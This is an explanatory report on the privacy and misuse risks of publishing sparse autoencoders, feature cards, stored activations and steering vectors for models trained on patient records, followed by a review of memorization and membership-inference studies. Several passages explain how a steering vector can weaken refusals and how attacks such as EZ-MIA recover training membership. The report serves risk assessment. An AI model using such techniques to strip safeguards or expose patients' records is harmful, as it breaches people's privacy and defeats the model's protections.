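# Privacy and misuse risks of publishing interpretability artifacts for models trained on sensitive data

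## What interpretability artifacts are and how publishing one could do harm

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until its predictions are good, but nobody writes down the rules it ends up following. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out those rules. Researchers build tools for looking inside a model and often publish them online. An interpretability artifact is anything published to explain or adjust a model's internal workings, other than the weights themselves.

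The best-known artifacts describe general-purpose models trained mostly on web text. If a hospital published the same kinds of files for a model trained on its patients' records, the files might disclose facts about those patients. They might also help someone weaken the model's safeguards, meaning the trained or added behavior that makes it refuse harmful requests or protect personal data.

### Activations and sparse autoencoders

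A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) define an activation as the output of one of these hidden layers. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because a single neuron, meaning one position in the list, may respond to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text alike, an example that Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeat in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept becomes a direction across many neurons.

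A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to undo the mixing. It rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) built *Gemma Scope*, a large public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and in their notation the encoder takes an activation $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ numbers and computes

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}),$$

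which gives a strength for each of $M$ features, with $M$ much larger than $n$. The function $\sigma$ does the sparsifying: it sets most of the strengths to zero. A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest. A JumpReLU SAE, the kind in Gemma Scope, keeps every strength above a threshold that it learns separately for each feature. The decoder then adds the surviving features back together:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

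Each column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. The reconstruction residual, $\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, is the part of $\mathbf{x}$ that the decoder fails to reproduce. Training minimizes the squared length of the residual plus a penalty on the number of active features.

For example, an activation might have two numbers, $\mathbf{x} = (3, 3.5)$, and a dictionary three directions, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. With the biases at zero, the encoder measures how far $\mathbf{x}$ points along each direction and gives strengths of 3, 3.5 and 4.6. A threshold of 4 sets the first two to zero, so $\mathbf{f} = (0, 0, 4.6)$. The decoder reconstructs the activation as $4.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.76, 3.68)$, which leaves a residual of $(0.24, -0.18)$. Anyone who also has the residual can add it to the reconstruction and recover the original activation exactly,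 so it matters whether a publisher releases residuals along with feature strengths.

Publishing an SAE means publishing its two matrices, biases and thresholds, without any text. Gemma Scope contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, each trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), and combines SAEs with transcoders, which predict part of a layer's output from its input.

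### Labels, cards and stored activations

An SAE's features have no names, so researchers label each one by collecting the passages on which it is strongest and asking a language model what those passages have in common. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), the researchers took a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a public web corpus, picked the 20 on which the feature was strongest, and gave five of them to GPT-4. They then tested the label by having a weaker model, GPT-3.5, try to predict the feature's strength on other fragments.

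A feature card shows a feature's label, examples and statistics. Neuronpedia, which its *Introduction* describes as a public database of data from inside models, hosts many of these cards. One card covers feature 4671 in layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, which gpt-4o-mini labeled "references to training datasets and their characteristics in machine learning contexts". The card draws on 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each from the Pile, a large public text collection. Another card shows that its feature fires on 0.046% of tokens and lists the words the feature makes the model more likely to produce, such as "explanation". Cards usually also show the passages where the feature fires most strongly, which means they reproduce somebody's text word for word. Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), illustrates an idiom feature with the word "hot" highlighted in "hot cakes".

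Stored activations are a by-product of SAE training, which needs billions of them. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes after calculating that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than computing them again. The activations for eight billion tokens at one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took up about 100 tebibytes at 32-bit precision, which works out to a list of about 3,400 numbers for each token. If a lab publishes its stored activations so that others can train SAEs, it releases a list like this for nearly every token of every document it used.

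Publishing only the feature strengths would take far less space, but it would not make them anonymous. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) examined sparse activations passed between two parties that each run part of one network. Most of the leakage, including leakage of identity, came from the positions of the nonzero numbers, and their values added only a little. The study used image models, not SAE features, so its result is only a warning about sparse codes.

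### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that someone adds to a model's activations during use to change its behavior. The common recipe starts from pairs: a prompt $p_i$ with a completion $c_i^+$ that shows the wanted behavior, and the same prompt with a completion $c_i^-$ that does not. Goel, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *PSA*, write $h_l(p, c)$ for the activation at the last token in layer $l$, and average the differences:

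$$v_l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h_l(p_i, c_i^+) - h_l(p_i, c_i^-)\right].$$

During use, the activation $h$ at each token becomes $h + \lambda v_l$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength.

Suppose there are two pairs. In the first, the activations are $(3, 1)$ for the wanted completion and $(1, 2)$ for the other, a difference of $(2, -1)$. In the second, they are $(2, 4)$ and $(2, 1)$, a difference of $(0, 3)$. The steering vector is the mean of the two differences, $(1, 1)$. Adding it with $\lambda = 2$ changes an activation of $(0.5, 2)$ to $(2.5, 4)$.

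A negative $\lambda$ pushes the model the opposite way, so a vector made to strengthen refusals can also, in principle, weaken them. Averaging also does not guarantee anonymity by itself. Someone who knows one of the two pairs can compute $2 \times (1, 1) - (2, -1) = (0, 3)$, which is exactly what the other pair contributed. With hundreds of pairs, the subtraction requires far more inside knowledge.

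### Three data sets that are easy to confuse

The model, the SAE, and the labels and steering vectors may each be based on different text. The SAE learned from activations, which someone produced by running text through the finished model, while the labels and steering vectors come from example text. In the Gemma 2 case, all three texts differ. Google trained Gemma 2 on its own corpus, Lieberum and colleagues trained nearly all of the SAEs on text from the distribution used for Gemma 1, and the Neuronpedia card takes its passages from the Pile.

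The data used to train the model, to train the SAE, and to label features or find examples can each be sensitive when the rest is not. Suppose a hospital adapts an open model to its clinical notes, then uses public medical abstracts to train the SAE and write the labels. Patients' text can reach the artifact only through what the model memorized. If the hospital instead leaves the open model unchanged and trains only the SAE on its notes, the SAE needs checking but the model does not. If it downloads both networks and uses the notes only to find examples for the cards, the cards may print what a doctor wrote about a patient, even though neither network was trained on the notes.

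Personal text gets into this work easily. The researchers behind *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used several web corpora and *Pride and Prejudice*, but for activation caches they used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations between people and chatbots. (The release itself lists only the transcoders.)

People labelling features may also be tempted to use the sensitive text for practical reasons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports the results of running 10 million tokens of web text through an SAE with 131,000 features. On average, 30% of the features in a layer fired no more than 200 times, and 15% never fired. With text closer to the SAE's own training data, the figures fell to 15% and 1%. Many features of an SAE trained on clinical notes would presumably not fire on public text, and the obvious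 remedy would be to label them using the notes.

### What an attacker can try to learn

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a training set. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record, such as an age, a postcode and a list of drugs, and works out a sensitive missing part, such as a diagnosis. Record linkage matches an unnamed record to a named person through details that also appear elsewhere. For example, a feature card might quote a note about an unusual farm accident that a local newspaper covered. Reconstruction recovers all or much of a record. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) also lists property inference, which targets a property of the whole data set, such as the share of patients from one ethnic group.

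In membership inference, the attacker normally already has a person's record and learns whether it was in the training set. How much that reveals depends on how the cohort was selected. Membership in a training set of every patient a large hospital saw in ten years shows that a person once went to that hospital, while membership in a set drawn from its HIV clinic is very nearly a diagnosis. In the second case, an employer who has only an employee's routine blood results could learn of a probable HIV diagnosis that isn't in those results. NIST gives a study of patients with a rare disease as its example, and traces these attacks back to work on genomic data.

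Evaluating an attack requires both its true-positive rate, the share of real members it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of non-members it flags by mistake. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) shows how a single accuracy figure can mislead. It compares a hypothetical attack that is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for everyone else with one that is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have the same accuracy, but the first seriously breaches the privacy of that 0.1%, while the second is useless. The paper also tests a simple real attack that flags the examples a model predicts best. On an image classifier, this attack was 60% accurate overall but only 48% accurate on the 1% of examples where it was most confident of membership.

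They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, and *LeakBoost* (2026) still uses that measure. For example, if 1,000 people in a town of 100,000 are in a study, an attack with a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 10% flags 600 members and 9,900 other people, so about one accusation in eighteen is correct. An attack with a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags 100 members and 99 others. About half of its accusations are correct, which makes it far more dangerous to the members it finds, even though it finds far fewer of them.

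Averages and other summaries are open to such attacks too. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, an accurate average of $n$ records allows a simple threshold test to pick out at least one of them. The average must have enough coordinates, on the order of $n + \alpha^2 n^2 \log(1/\beta)$, where $\alpha$ measures the error in the average and $\beta$ limits the false alarms. A steering vector has thousands of coordinates and may come from a few hundred pairs. The theorem doesn't prove that steering vectors leak, because real activations may not meet its assumptions, but it is a reason to test them.

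### Differential privacy

Running attacks can show that an artifact leaks, but a failed attack leaves open the chance that a better one would work. Differential privacy (DP) is a guarantee that covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. NIST (2025), announcing its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, describes DP as a technology that quantifies the risk to individuals when their information appears in a data set. In words, what gets published should hardly depend on any one record. In symbols, let $\mathcal{A}$ be the randomized procedure that turns a data set into a publication, and let $D$ and $D'$ be data sets that differ in a single record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-DP if, for every such pair and every set $Q$ of possible outputs,

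$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in Q] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') \in Q] + \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 11%, and with $\varepsilon = 1$, it can multiply that probability by at most about 2.7. The term $\delta$ is a small allowance for outcomes where this limit fails. Publishers achieve DP by adding calibrated random noise, as Goel and colleagues do for steering vectors.

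The definition limits how accurate an attack can be. Let $Q$ be the set of all publications that would lead an attacker to call somebody a member. The true-positive rate then cannot exceed $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false-positive rate, plus $\delta$. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta$ at one in 100,000, the ceiling is 0.27%. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 8 puts the ceiling above 100%, so it no longer limits the true-positive rate. The words "differentially private" therefore mean little without the values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ and a statement of what counts as a record. *A glossary of differential privacy terms* distinguishes protection for a single item from protection for a user who contributed many, and a patient with forty notes in the training set needs the second kind.

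Later processing cannot weaken a DP guarantee, as long as it does not take the sensitive data as input again. Under that condition, if $\mathcal{A}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-DP, then so is $f \circ \mathcal{A}$ for any function $f$. A hospital that trains its model with DP can therefore build and label an SAE using public text and keep the original guarantee. If it goes back to the notes to find examples for the cards, the guarantee does not cover the cards.

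### What the attacker already holds

Someone who has only the artifact can read the cards, search the labels and compare what they find with newspapers or social media. They usually cannot check a suspected record against an SAE or a steering vector, because they have no way to turn the record into activations.

Public weights remove that obstacle. The attacker can, on their own computer and unobserved, run any text through the model, compute its activations and residuals, and try a steering vector at any strength. NIST calls this white-box access, as opposed to black-box access, which only allows queries.

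A hosted model can give users much more access than an ordinary chat window while leaving the operator more control than publishing the weights would. Neuronpedia lets visitors search over 50 million features and vectors, run their own text through a model to find the top matches, and steer a model's output. The operator can log what people do, limit it, or take a feature down, whereas published weights can't be recalled.

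Data similar to the sensitive data also helps an attacker. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* reports that an attacker with such data found more leakage from the positions of active numbers than the standard white-box audit did. For hospital records, that attacker could be another hospital or a data broker.

A publisher has to weigh the marginal risk, which is the harm that an artifact makes possible beyond what people can already do without it. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026), a study of public SAEs, includes an ethics statement that acknowledges its methods could contribute to reverse engineering but identifies no direct risk beyond that of existing interpretability methods. This is a good argument for public models and public data. If a model's weights are already online, anyone can make a refusal vector from a batch of invented prompts, so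 publishing another adds little risk. A steering vector made from private consultations is different, since no outsider could compute it. The risk of misuse and the risk for patients need separate assessments because one file can add almost nothing to the first and quite a lot to the second.

### The case for publishing

Withholding artifacts also has drawbacks. Producing Gemma Scope took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, which few university groups could repeat. Google DeepMind gave safety as a main reason for the release, saying outside researchers might use the tools to build better safeguards against hallucinations and against deception or manipulation by autonomous AI agents. In its documentation for the newer version, Google suggests using Gemma Scope to debug jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Researchers studying how refusals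 fail need much the same access as attackers trying to cause those failures.

Publication also lets outsiders check the tools. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) audited publicly released SAEs and labels across three sizes of Gemma 3, and repeated the work on a Llama model with SAEs from another group. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behavior. A third study then found that both were partly right and that their methods made them incomparable. The paper also names medical AI as an area where interpretability findings are underused because nobody can certify them. Patients have a stake in outside audits too. If a clinical model has a feature that tracks ethnicity, an outside auditor might never know to look for it without the SAE, but with the SAE could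 test whether the model's advice depends on it.

Researchers have debated publication before, mostly out of worry that interpretability findings would speed up the development of more powerful AI. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, Neel Nanda is "pretty opposed to secrecy or paralysis", while Nate Soares would prefer a large community that shares freely among its members but is closed to outsiders. The post recommends a middle course called differential publishing, in which work with a high potential for harm goes first to a few trusted people and organizations, and the rest is shared widely. This scheme would suit cached activations from a cancer ward's patient data at least as well as a new insight into transformers.

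## What models trained on patient records memorize

Anyone publishing an SAE or a steering vector needs to know how much the model has memorized, even when researchers built the artifact from public text. Published test results vary widely. Researchers have extracted almost nothing about individual patients from models trained on coded hospital records, but a model trained on family doctors' notes reproduced passages from those notes when researchers gave it the details found on an appointment reminder.

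### Prediction and memorization

Most tests of memorization give a model the beginning of a training record and check what it produces next. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal, 2026) borrows its definition of extractable text from research on language models. A passage is extractable if the model, always picking the most probable next token, reproduces it exactly when given the text that came before it in training.

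Memorization is hard to identify in patient records because illnesses often occur together. Suppose 4% of a hospital's patients have hepatitis C, but 40% of its patients with opioid dependence do. A model that has learned this pattern is given a training patient's record that mentions opioid dependence, and 40 of its 100 continuations mention hepatitis C. The patient does have hepatitis C, so those 40 continuations are correct and sensitive. But the model would have written much the same thing if the hospital had deleted that patient's record before training. Anyone reading the output may still learn something true about the patient, just as a doctor might guess it from the opioid dependence. Differential privacy doesn't prevent such guesses, because it only limits how much any single record can affect the model.

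To detect memorization, researchers need to compare training patients with similar patients the model never saw. If the model writes hepatitis C in 40% of continuations for unseen patients with both conditions and 42% for training patients with both, memorization can account for about two percentage points. If the figure for training patients were 90%, the model would almost certainly have retained something about them.

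### Models of coded hospital records

In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) designed six tests and ran them on EHRMamba2, a model that reads a patient's history as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and lab results. The model can continue the sequence or turn it into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the history. It was trained on MIMIC-IV, a set of de-identified hospital records available to researchers, so the team knew exactly which patients' records were in the training data.

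The simplest test measured how well the model could reconstruct the records of 3,000 training patients. The researchers gave it either a patient's age or their first 10, 20 or 50 codes, then compared the next 100 codes it generated with the real ones. Their measure counted two drugs for the same condition as similar and penalized events that came at the wrong time. Longer prompts produced closer matches, but the best matches were short histories full of routine lab tests, mostly with normal results, which a model could guess for many people.

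Another test covered diagnoses that carry a stigma, in three groups: infectious diseases such as HIV, substance abuse, and mental illness. The researchers removed any code for the condition from the prompt, sampled many continuations, and flagged a patient if the condition appeared in more than 30% of them. With only demographic information in the prompt, they flagged nobody. With 50 codes in the prompt, they flagged 202 patients for mental illness. Of those, 72% had such a diagnosis, but the test found only 11% of all the patients who did. For infectious disease, they flagged 23 patients, of whom 41% had such a diagnosis, and found fewer than 2% of the real cases.

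The team then had to decide which of these hits reflected memorization. One prompt contained a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV in over 30% of continuations. Tonekaboni and colleagues regard this as sound clinical reasoning, since low counts are common in people with HIV. Another prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who was transferred to an emergency department and soon discharged. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations, and the researchers counted this as a failure because they saw no relevant clue in the prompt. That seems too strict, because drinking is a common cause of falls and a model could infer alcohol abuse from them without having memorized any patient's record.

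One test for memorization changes the patient's age and leaves the rest of the record alone. A prediction that vanishes when the age changes slightly probably came from one person's record. In a toy model rigged so that any sequence beginning with 0, 1 always led to a rare digit, 9, changing the first digit cut the share of continuations containing a 9 from 100% to about 2.5%. In EHRMamba2, predictions of hepatitis C and alcohol abuse held steady across nearby ages, which suggests they reflect general patterns. The test can miss memorization when a prediction depends on something other than age, such as an unusual series of drugs.

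The embeddings appeared to reveal even less. The researchers trained classifiers to predict the sensitive diagnoses from them, and these reached an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.57. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. But when the same model continued a 50-code history, its predictions reached an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75 for the same groups of diagnoses, so its internal state must contain some information about them. A better classifier would presumably find more of it. An attacker might also compare embeddings for another purpose, such as linking two brain scans of the same person.

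Some patients are easier to identify than others, so the team looked separately at people with a diagnosis or procedure that appeared only once in the training data. Prompting with the patient's age and the rare code produced two worrying results, for sedative dependence and for a mild manic episode. However, both codes practically state the sensitive category being tested, so the output added little to what was already in the prompt. The team also examined patients over 85, who make up about 5% of the data set. The model flagged none of them for any sensitive condition at any prompt length. This is reassuring, but it covers only one test, and an attacker could use others.

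### Random labels as a control

In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) centered their study on comparing training patients with unseen patients. They trained a model with 49.5 million parameters on 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients and held out 28,560 others for validation. To measure reconstruction, they picked 3,000 patients from each group, gave the model up to 400 tokens of each patient's history and had it generate the next 100. Reconstruction improved with more history for both groups. The model did better on training patients only when given 320 to 400 tokens of history, and then by only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points. Without the unseen patients for comparison, the whole improvement from longer histories might have looked like memorization.

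They also tried to extract a diagnosis of depression. For 300 training patients and 300 unseen ones, all with depression in their records, they prompted the model with the shortest opening of the record that no other training patient shared, and sampled 20 continuations of up to 1,000 tokens. At the checkpoint with the best validation loss, depression appeared in 16.4% of continuations for training patients and 16.8% for unseen ones. It also wrongly appeared in 11.0% and 12.0% of continuations for matched patients without the diagnosis. The attack was limited because about a third of the patients with depression had their first depression code more than 1,000 tokens into the record, which the generated text might not reach.

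A third experiment removed medical prediction altogether. The researchers trained a second model on the same records, but added a randomly chosen label, A or B, to the end of each patient's history. Researchers call such a planted item a canary. Medical knowledge doesn't help anyone predict a random label, so a model that does better than chance on its training patients must have retained something about them individually. If $\pi_i$ is the probability the model gives to patient $i$'s true label rather than the other one, the patient's memorization score is

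$$\mu_i = 2\pi_i - 1.$$

A model that gives the right label a probability of 60% scores 0.2. A model that is completely certain of a label scores 1 if the label is right and −1 if it is wrong.

The AUROC for training patients rose from 0.512 early in training to 0.549 at the best checkpoint, while for unseen patients it was 0.500. At that checkpoint, 30,529 training patients had scores above 0.1 and 22,311 had scores below −0.1. Without memorization the two counts should be roughly equal, so the surplus of 8,218, or 3.6% of the training set, shows that the model retained traces of individual records. These traces were very faint, since only one patient scored above 0.5 and one below −0.5, so an attacker could not have confidently inferred anyone's label.

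A weak result like this could also come from an insensitive test. To rule that out, the team overtrained a model on only 1,000 patients, which recovered their labels almost perfectly. In their paper on synthetic records, Stibbe and colleagues report that this model's reconstructions of its training patients also approached perfect accuracy as the prompts got longer, while those of unseen patients stayed poor. The model strongly favored one label for about 23,000 of the 28,560 unseen patients but was right only half the time, so a model's confidence about a patient is poor evidence that it memorized their record.

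The random labels also have limits, because they required training a separate model and because remembering one arbitrary label is different from remembering a diagnosis. No one has yet shown how closely the two are related in a normally trained model.

### Patients hidden by averages

Most privacy evaluations of medical models report a single figure for all patients. Stibbe and colleagues compared four systems that generate synthetic patient records and found that each had been tested with a different membership inference attack, with every result reported as an average. One evaluation discarded the order of events before running the test.

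Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) showed in *Nature* that a low average privacy risk can hide a high risk for some patients. A Japanese summary by Nature Asia (2026) says that they used seven large clinical data sets, including medical images, heart traces and health records, and that membership inference was almost error-free on the most vulnerable patients. The number of such patients grew substantially with the model's capacity. Groups underrepresented by disease, race, insurance, sex or imaging protocol faced disproportionately high risk. Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* explains that earlier studies had found attacks no better than chance because they measured only the average risk.

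This makes Tonekaboni and colleagues' membership result less reassuring. They compared 10,000 samples from their training and test patients and found no statistically significant difference in scores, but a few people could still have stood out sharply. The random-label experiment did look for such outliers and found almost none, but a patient with a very unusual record may be recognizable even if the model did not retain an arbitrary letter at the end of it. Knolle and colleagues want developers to assess the risk to each patient before releasing a model, according to Knolle's university (TUM, 2026). They leave open whether the risk is also unequal across patients for attacks that recover more than membership.

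### A model trained on doctors' notes

Training on free text gave a much more alarming result. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) continued training Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model with about nine billion parameters, on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients at 192 small US family practices. The notes still contained names and other identifiers. The researchers chose only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, such as depression, HIV or a past abortion, to study the people whom disclosure would hurt most.

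The researchers then imagined attackers with different levels of knowledge about a patient. A casual acquaintance might know the patient's age, gender, job, marital status and number of children. A relative might also know some of their medication. Someone who saw an appointment reminder would know the patient's name, date of birth, visit date, doctor and practice. The most knowledgeable attacker had part of an actual note. The researchers removed clues to the target diagnosis from medication lists and excluded patients whose note fragments mentioned that diagnosis.

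With only the acquaintance's knowledge, 4.8% of the generated text matched the patient's notes for at least 30 tokens in a row. This rose to 85.6% with the largest note fragment. Given only the appointment details, the model reproduced some of the patient's notes in 95.9% of its outputs. Those outputs drew on 2.81 different notes on average, so a reminder for one visit could bring up text from other visits.

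For each of six diagnoses, the study assembled 400 patients. Half came from the training set and half from outside it, and 100 patients in each half had the diagnosis. The study matched the patients on age, sex and number of notes. The table gives the average AUROC for the training patients and how far it exceeded the AUROC for the unseen patients.

| What the attacker knows | Average AUROC, training patients | Advantage over unseen patients |
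|---|---|---|
| Public facts | 0.528 | 0.000 |
| Public facts and name | 0.568 | 0.020 |
| Public facts, name and medication | 0.593 | 0.024 |
| Appointment details | 0.739 | 0.223 |

Only the appointment details produced a large advantage. The AUROC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, which was 0.29 and 0.32 higher, respectively, than for unseen patients. Adding part of a note increased copying but did not further improve the average recovery of diagnoses.

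The AUROC covers only outputs that referred to the condition, which were about a third of outputs for HIV and abortion, averaged over all levels of attacker knowledge. In the HIV comparison, the positive patients inside and outside the training set differed noticeably in sex, despite the matching. Every HIV disclosure prompted by appointment details was correct, but close to half of the patients in that comparison had HIV, compared with 0.9% of the full training set. A false-positive rate of 1% could easily go unnoticed among the roughly 110 HIV-negative training patients in the comparison, but across the full training set it would produce about as many false disclosures as there are patients with HIV.

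The evaluation also shows how easily a prediction can be counted as a leak. GPT-5 judged whether each output disclosed a diagnosis, and it often wrongly counted outputs that mentioned only symptoms. Human reviewers overturned 890 of its 1,084 positive judgments of that kind. The published results use the corrected labels.

Much of the memorized text was harmless. When the researchers prompted the model with appointment details, 36% of the memorized tokens were template text, such as lists of symptoms the patient did not have. About 45% of the memorized passages appeared in more than one patient's notes, and some appeared in the notes of over 8,000 people. But more than a third of the revealing passages unique to one patient occurred in several of that patient's notes. Doctors often copy text forward between visits, and each copy gives the model another chance to learn it.

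### Why the results differ

Across the studies, attackers who knew only a few general facts about a person recovered little or nothing that came from the training data. Results differed for attackers who knew more. In Stibbe and colleagues' study, knowing four hundred tokens of medical history gave an attacker an advantage of less than one percentage point, while in Ronaghi and colleagues' model, knowing five routine facts about an appointment exposed a great deal.

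Identifiers are probably a large part of the reason. In the family practice data, each note opened with visit details, including the patient's name and date of birth, and the average patient had 14 notes. The model had many chances to link a name to a medical history, and the attacker's prompt looked like the top of a note. MIMIC-IV contains no real names, and Stibbe and colleagues' version replaced dates with the time between events. Their depression prompts were unique to each patient, but each patient contributed only one sequence of codes, with no repeated header and no paragraphs pasted from the previous visit.

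Model size may also matter. Knolle and colleagues found more exposed patients in larger models, and Qwen3.5-9B has around 180 times as many parameters as the model of coded records. Qwen3.5-9B had also already been trained on English, so more of its training on the notes may have gone toward learning their particular details, though none of these studies tested this. Nor did any of them vary the identifiers, repetition, model size and type of data one at a time. Ronaghi and colleagues propose repeating their evaluation on de-identified notes, which would at least test the effect of identifiers.

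Until someone does that, a hospital that has adapted a large language model to its notes shouldn't rely on reassuring results from small models of coded records. De-identifying the notes first would probably help, but Ronaghi and colleagues point out that software misses some identifiers, and that a person's job, location and family history can still identify them.

### Membership inference on fine-tuned models

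Membership inference requires a model to retain much less detail than reconstruction does. It has improved quickly for fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further on a smaller data set. Hospitals often adapt models this way.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, January 2026) introduced an attack called EZ-MIA. The attacker runs a suspected text through both the fine-tuned model and the original model, and records the probability each gives to every correct token. The attack ignores tokens where the fine-tuned model's top guess was right, because these are usually easy and both models do well on them whether or not the text was in the training set. At the remaining positions, training on the text should have raised the correct token's probability, even if not enough to make it the top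 guess.

If $\delta^{(t)}$ is the change in the log-probability of the correct token at position $t$, the score is

$$\text{EZ} = \frac{\text{sum of the increases in } \delta^{(t)}}{\text{sum of the decreases in } \delta^{(t)}},$$

with the decreases counted as positive numbers. Suppose the fine-tuned model guesses wrong at four places in a note, and the changes there are 0.8, 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3. The increases add up to 1.6 and the decreases to 0.2, which gives a score of 8. For another note the changes are 0.4, −0.5, 0.2 and −0.3, and the score is 0.6 divided by 0.8, or 0.75. An attacker would suspect the first note of having been in the training set.

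The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on Wikipedia text and tested EZ-MIA on 10,000 passages from the training set and 10,000 others. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, EZ-MIA detected 14.0% of the training passages, while the best earlier method detected 1.8%. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 candidate records, 100 of which were in the training set, and both attacks work as well on them as on the Wikipedia passages. EZ-MIA would correctly flag about 14 of the 100 training records, and the older method would flag about 2. Each would also wrongly flag about 10 other records. More than half of the records EZ-MIA flagged would therefore be from the training set, compared with about one in six for the older method.

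That result also rules out a strong differential privacy guarantee for this model. If we ignore the tiny $\delta$ term, $e^{\varepsilon}$ must be at least 140, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least 4.9. The estimate is slightly rough because 0.1% of 10,000 passages is only 10.

The fine-tuning method strongly affects how many members an attack can detect. Ilić and colleagues compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, with LoRA, which keeps them fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. After full fine-tuning of the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 on news articles, EZ-MIA detected 98.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With LoRA it detected 4.3%. In the example of 10,000 candidates, EZ-MIA would correctly identify 98 members after full fine-tuning and 4 after LoRA, with about 10 false accusations in each case. Ilić and colleagues tried only one LoRA configuration,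 so other settings might leak more.

In April, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026) published a successor in *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*. They fine-tuned ten models on three collections of text, which gave them as many labeled members and non-members as they wanted, and trained a small network to tell the two apart. On seven models not used in its training, the network detected an average of 17.1% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, compared with 6.1% for EZ-MIA. It also worked on models with quite different internal designs, although EZ-MIA did better on one of them at that false-positive rate.

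Neither paper used patient records. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026) tested a related attack on models fine-tuned with two public collections of clinical notes. For a Llama model with one billion parameters, the attack detected 42.5% of the notes used in training from one collection at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only 8.2% from the other, which consists of synthetic notes. Because the rate varies so much with the data, a hospital would have to measure it on its own model.

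Real patients also tend to have more than one note. Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, found that their attacks worked better when they averaged the scores of all the records from one hospital admission, and generally better still when they averaged the scores of all of a patient's records. Averaging cancels out some of the noise in the scores, and if the errors were independent, combining 14 notes would shrink it by a factor of about 3.7. An attack that looks weak on single notes could therefore be quite strong against someone with a long medical history.

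Other comparisons exaggerate the danger. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *CheckMIABench* that small differences between the members and non-members in a test can make an attack look better than it is. If all the training notes date from before 2025 and all the others from after, a program can tell them apart by date without using the model. Some such "blind" methods have outperformed published attacks on the same benchmarks. A sound test needs members and non-members from the same source and period.

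These newer attacks also help explain the weak membership result for EHRMamba2. Tonekaboni and colleagues used an attack based on the least probable tokens, without comparing the model to an earlier version. Ilić and colleagues tested a later form of that method and found it much weaker than EZ-MIA. A model trained from scratch on patient records is somewhat protected because it has no earlier version for an attacker to download, but a hospital that fine-tunes a public model lacks that protection. All of these attacks use only the model's outputs, so they don't use any further membership signals inside the model.

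### From membership to reconstruction

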